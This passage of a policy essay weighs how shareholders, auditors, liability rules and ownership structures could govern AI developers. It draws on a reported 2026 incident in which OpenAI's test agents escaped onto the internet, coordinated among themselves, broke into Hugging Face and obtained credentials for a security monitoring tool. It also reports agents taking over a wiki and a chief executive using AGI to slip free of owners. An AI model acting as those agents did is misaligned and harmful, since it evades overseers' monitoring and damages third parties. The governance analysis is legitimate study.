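| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and linked it to Hugging Face | OpenAI's investigators and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

An ordinary shareholder could not have known that OpenAI was responsible until eight days after the break-in ended. The OpenAI Foundation has better access. Its safety committee chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information the board receives about safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). But on July 5 the managers in charge did not know about the message board, so even if they had told Kolter everything they knew that day, he would have heard about a crashed server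 and an intruder with administrator rights, but not about agents working together.

Someone who knew what the internal team saw in May would have had about six weeks to prevent the break-in, but would also have had to understand what it meant. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that engineers who saw unauthorised traffic in May grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

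Another warning was much easier to understand. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times. If someone had shown an owner those emails, she could have acted on them without knowing anything about server traffic.

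Other developers had this problem too. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's managers had not looked for these cases before then, so its trustees could hardly have learned of them from the managers.

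Public shareholders know even less. In September, outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI then published rules for reporting such incidents and disclosed six more. The rules are voluntary (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026), so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose an incident.

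### Auditors, risk committees and decision records

Schuett thinks internal auditors could give an AI developer's directors a more accurate picture of the risk and hear whistleblowers' complaints. The two OpenAI employees could have gone to the auditors when executives turned them down. The auditors might then have asked why the safeguards on OpenAI's public products were not running in its tests. OpenAI's technical report concludes that those safeguards would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe.

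Schuett accepts that auditors slow a company down, that they may lose their independence to senior managers, and that the benefits depend on the individual auditors' ability. An auditor who saw the traffic in May might have misread it just as the engineers did. Studies of other companies link internal audit to better fraud prevention and information security, but fraud and security breaches have well-known warning signs.

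Few developers have promised such audits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most scored close to zero on plans to find risks nobody had identified before, such as agents building a message board. Many policies also left unclear who could veto a decision.

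A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could score much higher using practices that already exist. The scores measure written promises, and a company may be more or less careful than its policy requires. But vague promises are still a problem for owners, because an investor cannot easily tell when a company has broken one.

Auditors also need a director with the time and knowledge to use their reports, and a risk committee can provide one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A committee member willing to publish that is unlikely to accept every reassurance from managers. Still, the committee's best-known power,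 to halt the release of a model, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee would have had to know that the tests were unsafe and order safer ones.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each important decision before acting on it. The record would name the person who decided and state the evidence, any objections, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Staff would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary. The summary would leave out the names of people who objected, so that junior staff could speak freely, but would name any manager who overrode a serious warning.

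Such a record would have helped most with the two employees' emails, because an executive would have had to sign a written reason for continuing. It might also have helped on June 27, when the on-call staff let the test continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues want records to cover decisions to class an incident as minor, which is roughly what the staff did. But a large developer may make hundreds of such decisions a week, and tired staff may copy the same reason into every record. Lawyers may also advise managers to write as little as possible, since a court could use the record against the company. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident by late August, according to Sabin.

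Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a record changes nothing unless someone can act on it. But a company can start keeping one without waiting for a law or for its competitors. Shareholders could also ask how many decisions changed after someone objected. They could ask whether anyone has ever tested the power to stop a model, and a company that had never done so would at least have to say so.

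### Investors who own a slice of everything

Better information will not help if owners would rather take the risk. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $20 trillion, and its owners refuse to spend $30 billion a year to remove that risk. Now suppose $10 trillion of the loss would fall on other listed companies, through ruined factories, broken supply chains and lost customers.

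| | Universal owner with 5% of every listed company | Owner with 60% of the developer and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | 5% of $11 trillion, or $550 billion | 60% of $1 trillion, or $600 billion |
| Expected loss each year | $5.5 billion | $6 billion |
| Share of the precaution's cost | $1.5 billion | $18 billion |
| Wants the precaution? | Yes | No |

The two owners expect to lose almost the same amount, but the universal owner pays one-twelfth as much to prevent it. The size of her stake does not matter as long as she owns the same fraction of every company. If p is the yearly chance of the accident, V the developer's value, M the loss to other listed companies and C the cost of the precaution, she wants it whenever

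p × (V + M) > C

With these figures, she would want the precaution if other listed companies stood to lose more than $2 trillion. She would be less keen if she owned a larger percentage of the developer than of other companies. An investor with 5% of the developer but 1% of other companies would pay $1.5 billion a year to save $1.5 billion, so she would have no financial reason to favour or oppose the precaution.

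James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea of the universal owner around 2000, with large pension funds in mind. Supporters have mostly applied it to climate change, but it should apply to any danger large enough to damage the whole economy.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita challenged the theory in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), also mainly in relation to climate change. One of his objections is that the losses in a stock portfolio reflect only part of the harm that companies do. In the example, $9 trillion of the loss falls on people and businesses outside the stock market, and the universal owner ignores it. If the accident cost other listed companies only $1 trillion and everyone else $18 trillion, she would expect to lose $1 billion a year and would refuse to pay $1.5 billion, although the total harm would be the same.

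Tallarita also points out that an investment firm runs many funds and owes a duty to the investors in each. A technology fund may hold a large stake in an AI developer and little else, so the precaution would hurt its investors while helping those in a broad index fund. The firm cannot simply sacrifice one group for the other. It also has little financial incentive to act. If it charges investors 0.05% a year, saving them $4 billion adds about $2 million to its annual fees, which may not cover a serious campaign against a powerful company.

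Universal owners would also share in the benefits of AI. Suppose the only way to prevent the accident is a delay that costs the developer $30 billion a year and other listed companies $150 billion a year in lost productivity. Society would still gain $20 billion a year on average from the delay, but an owner with 5% of every listed company would lose $9 billion a year to save $5.5 billion. She might then push for speed more strongly than the developer's other shareholders.

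The record of pension funds supports some of this scepticism, since funds with similarly broad holdings behaved differently depending on the politics of the people in charge. Universal owners also lack the votes to replace the board at any leading developer except Microsoft. A founder's fortune is usually much less diversified. So universal owners, who have the best financial reason to want safety, mostly lack the control held by people with less financial reason to want it.

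### Making developers pay or insure

Governments could instead make an accident cost the developer's owners more. Companies and bankers took more care when they had more to lose, but current penalties for AI developers can be tiny by comparison. Under California's SB 53, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety policy, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Owners in the example save an average of $20 billion a year by skipping the precaution, which is 20,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

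Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause even if nobody could prove negligence. This would help victims who cannot reconstruct what went wrong inside a model. But limited liability would still cap what the owners could lose.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this limit. Courts would charge developers extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that owners paid for the risk of a catastrophe before one bankrupted the company. Suppose the careless company also has a 10% yearly chance of a minor accident, which the same precaution would prevent. Its owners already expect to lose $10 billion a year from the catastrophe. For the precaution to be worth $30 billion a year to them, they would have to expect to lose another $20 billion a year from minor accidents, so a court would have to charge $200 billion for each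 one.

A trillion-dollar company could pay that, but an American court would probably not order it. If the minor accident did $1 billion of damage, the extra charge would be 200 times the harm. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times a victim's losses will rarely be constitutional. The court would also have to estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", but experts could argue for years about how much worse it might have been. Heavy charges for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide them, so owners and regulators would know less.

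Compulsory insurance could give owners another source of information if insurers demanded inspections. But insurers set prices from past accidents, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. A single catastrophe could also produce claims on thousands of policies at once.

The American nuclear industry offers a partial model. Each operator buys private insurance and must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at anyone's reactor, so operators have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. If five AI developers, each worth $1 trillion, had to contribute up to $200 billion after an accident at any of them, their owners would start to worry about a reckless competitor. But the failed company and the other four could pay at most $1.8 trillion of the $20 trillion loss, leaving taxpayers and victims to bear more than 90% of it.

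### Spreading ownership across the world

If ordinary people owned the developers, the people at risk would also have votes. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting individuals, investment funds and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform economies and national security. In one version, investors from any single country could own up to perhaps 20%. Governments would still regulate the companies, and could ban a product or stop development until it met safety standards.

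Much of Bostrom's case is political. If powerful people and rival countries owned part of the company, they would have a reason to respect its property and might be less eager to race against it. Bostrom also expects shareholders to care about more than profit, because AGI could affect their lives in many other ways. In principle, that would give them more reason to want to stop a danger.

How much it would help depends on how many shares each person holds. In the $20 trillion accident, the damage outside the company comes to about $2,400 for each of the world's 8 billion people. For someone who would bear that average loss and owns $500 of shares, the precaution costs $15 a year, or 3% of her shares, and saves about $29, or 1% of her shares and other losses combined. She would vote for it. If she owned $10,000 of shares, she would pay $300 to save about $124, so she would vote against it.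 She would favor the precaution only if she owned less than about $1,200 of shares.

Most votes would belong to people well above that line because, as Bostrom notes, the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Rich shareholders might still support the precaution. Avoiding an accident that threatened their lives would be worth far more to them than $2,400, and even modest concern for other people could persuade them. Wide ownership therefore works best for dangers that nobody can pay to escape, and less well for those that fall mainly on the poor.

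Bostrom's plan could also leave founders in charge. One of its illustrations has a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, and some of these shares could go to founders. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread too, but a company has little reason to spread them if investors will buy its shares anyway, as they bought Anthropic's.

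Critics also object that the plan would reward early investors for paying to build something dangerous. If several companies were developing AGI and one refused to sell a harmful product, a rival might sell it instead, a problem Bostrom acknowledges.

### Whether one developer can slow down alone

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow itself but cannot slow the others. A developer that stops alone could lose its place to less careful competitors without making anyone safer.

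If this is right, it weakens the case for relying on even a well-informed owner with every vote. Suppose the developer in the example buys the precaution and removes its own 1% risk. This slows its work, and some customers and researchers leave for a careless rival, whose yearly risk rises by 0.8 percentage points. The total risk falls by only 0.2 points. If an accident at the rival would do the same damage, a universal owner with 5% of everything would save $1.1 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion she pays, so she would no longer want the precaution.

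An investor who owns part of two competing AI developers might want a precaution if both companies took it, even if she wouldn't want one to take it alone. In theory, this makes universal owners, who hold shares across the whole market, the shareholders best placed to end a race between developers. But an investor who asks competitors to slow down together may face an antitrust lawsuit. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The firms denied it. Universal owners also have no votes at DeepSeek, which might gain if its rivals slowed down.

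The race argument can also become an excuse. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some work and delayed its Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training. The pauses were short, and later versions of Astra were on sale by November, but they show that a developer can pause without an agreement. They are weaker evidence that a developer would pause to protect only outsiders, because OpenAI's agents had broken into its own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, so better safeguards would protect the company too.

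Longer pauses cost more because developers have already committed to buying computing power. Anthropic's commitments for the year after September 2026 average about $6 billion a month, and it would probably owe most of that even if it were not training a new model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the public should trust companies competing for customers and investors to set their own pace. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can gain from a general slowdown if it gives rivals less chance to catch up. This incentive is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce the rules, though it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

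Amodei committed Anthropic to one step that needed no agreement, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to do the same. Amodei also proposed coordination among companies in democratic countries and eventually a global agreement that included China. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), President Trump rejected slowing down, saying it would give China an advantage. The evaluators may give outsiders better information, but on their own they can only issue warnings.

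### Acting before the damage is done

Even an owner with no competitors would have to act quickly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of a board within 24 days of the dispute becoming public, which is fast for an owner. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet on July 8 and had finished breaking into Hugging Face by July 13. Replacing directors can make a company safer in the future, but it is too slow to stop an accident like this.

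The gap may widen if AI research is automated. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it could have AI capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate is several months to several years. Automated researchers could build better automated researchers, so a company might make more progress between two quarterly board meetings than it once made in a year. Directors' understanding of the models could then be badly out of date by the next meeting.

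Owners can partly solve this by agreeing in advance when the company must stop. Stock exchanges decide beforehand how far prices must fall before trading halts, so that nobody has to argue about it during a panic. A developer could similarly require a team to stop a test if it finds an agent on the internet without permission, and to restart only when someone outside the team approves. With such a rule, OpenAI would have stopped in late May if the team that saw the agents had followed it.

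Rules like this produce false alarms. If 99 out of 100 stops prove unnecessary, researchers will press for a looser rule or stop reporting what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest that developers publish how long they take to build a model and how long to check it. If building time kept falling and checking time did not, owners would have an early sign that checks were falling behind, even if they could not judge the models themselves.

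### When a company no longer needs its owners

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note with tentative conclusions, raises the more basic concern that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, make a deal with them, or ignore them.

Owners' legal rights work because other people act on them. When shareholders elect a new board and it dismisses the chief executive, staff stop taking her orders, banks stop accepting her signature and courts back the directors. A company also needs investors' money and employees' work. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had to bring back the chief executive they had dismissed because almost all of the staff threatened to leave. If AI could do most of the staff's jobs, employees would have much less power to bring back a chief executive or remove one by threatening to leave. A company that earned enormous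 sums from its models would not need new investors either. The chief executive might then keep control in practice as long as the models obeyed her.

It therefore matters whom the models obey. Forethought expects that a developer's governing board would by default have the final say over the instructions that shape its AI. But a board with formal authority may still leave the passwords with the chief executive. Developers could require several people to approve any change to a model's basic instructions. Bostrom mentions a related idea for governments, in which several parties could jointly disable important AI hardware remotely. These controls would have to withstand attempts by the AI, as well as by managers, to bypass them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

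Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the state has far more force and could take over the company. So the public might still have some defence if shareholders lost control. But even if shareholders kept control of a company that powerful, its largest owners, probably a small fraction of society, would have power over everyone else. Partly for that reason, Forethought sees advantages in a project led by several democratic governments.

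Bostrom's plan would make it as hard and expensive as possible for a government to seize an AI company, because investors will not buy shares in a foreign company without that assurance. But if Forethought is right, the threat of seizure is one of the main checks on a private developer after its shareholders have lost their power. Bostrom would let governments keep the right to halt development by law, but a company able to ignore its owners might obey such an order only if the government could still enforce it.
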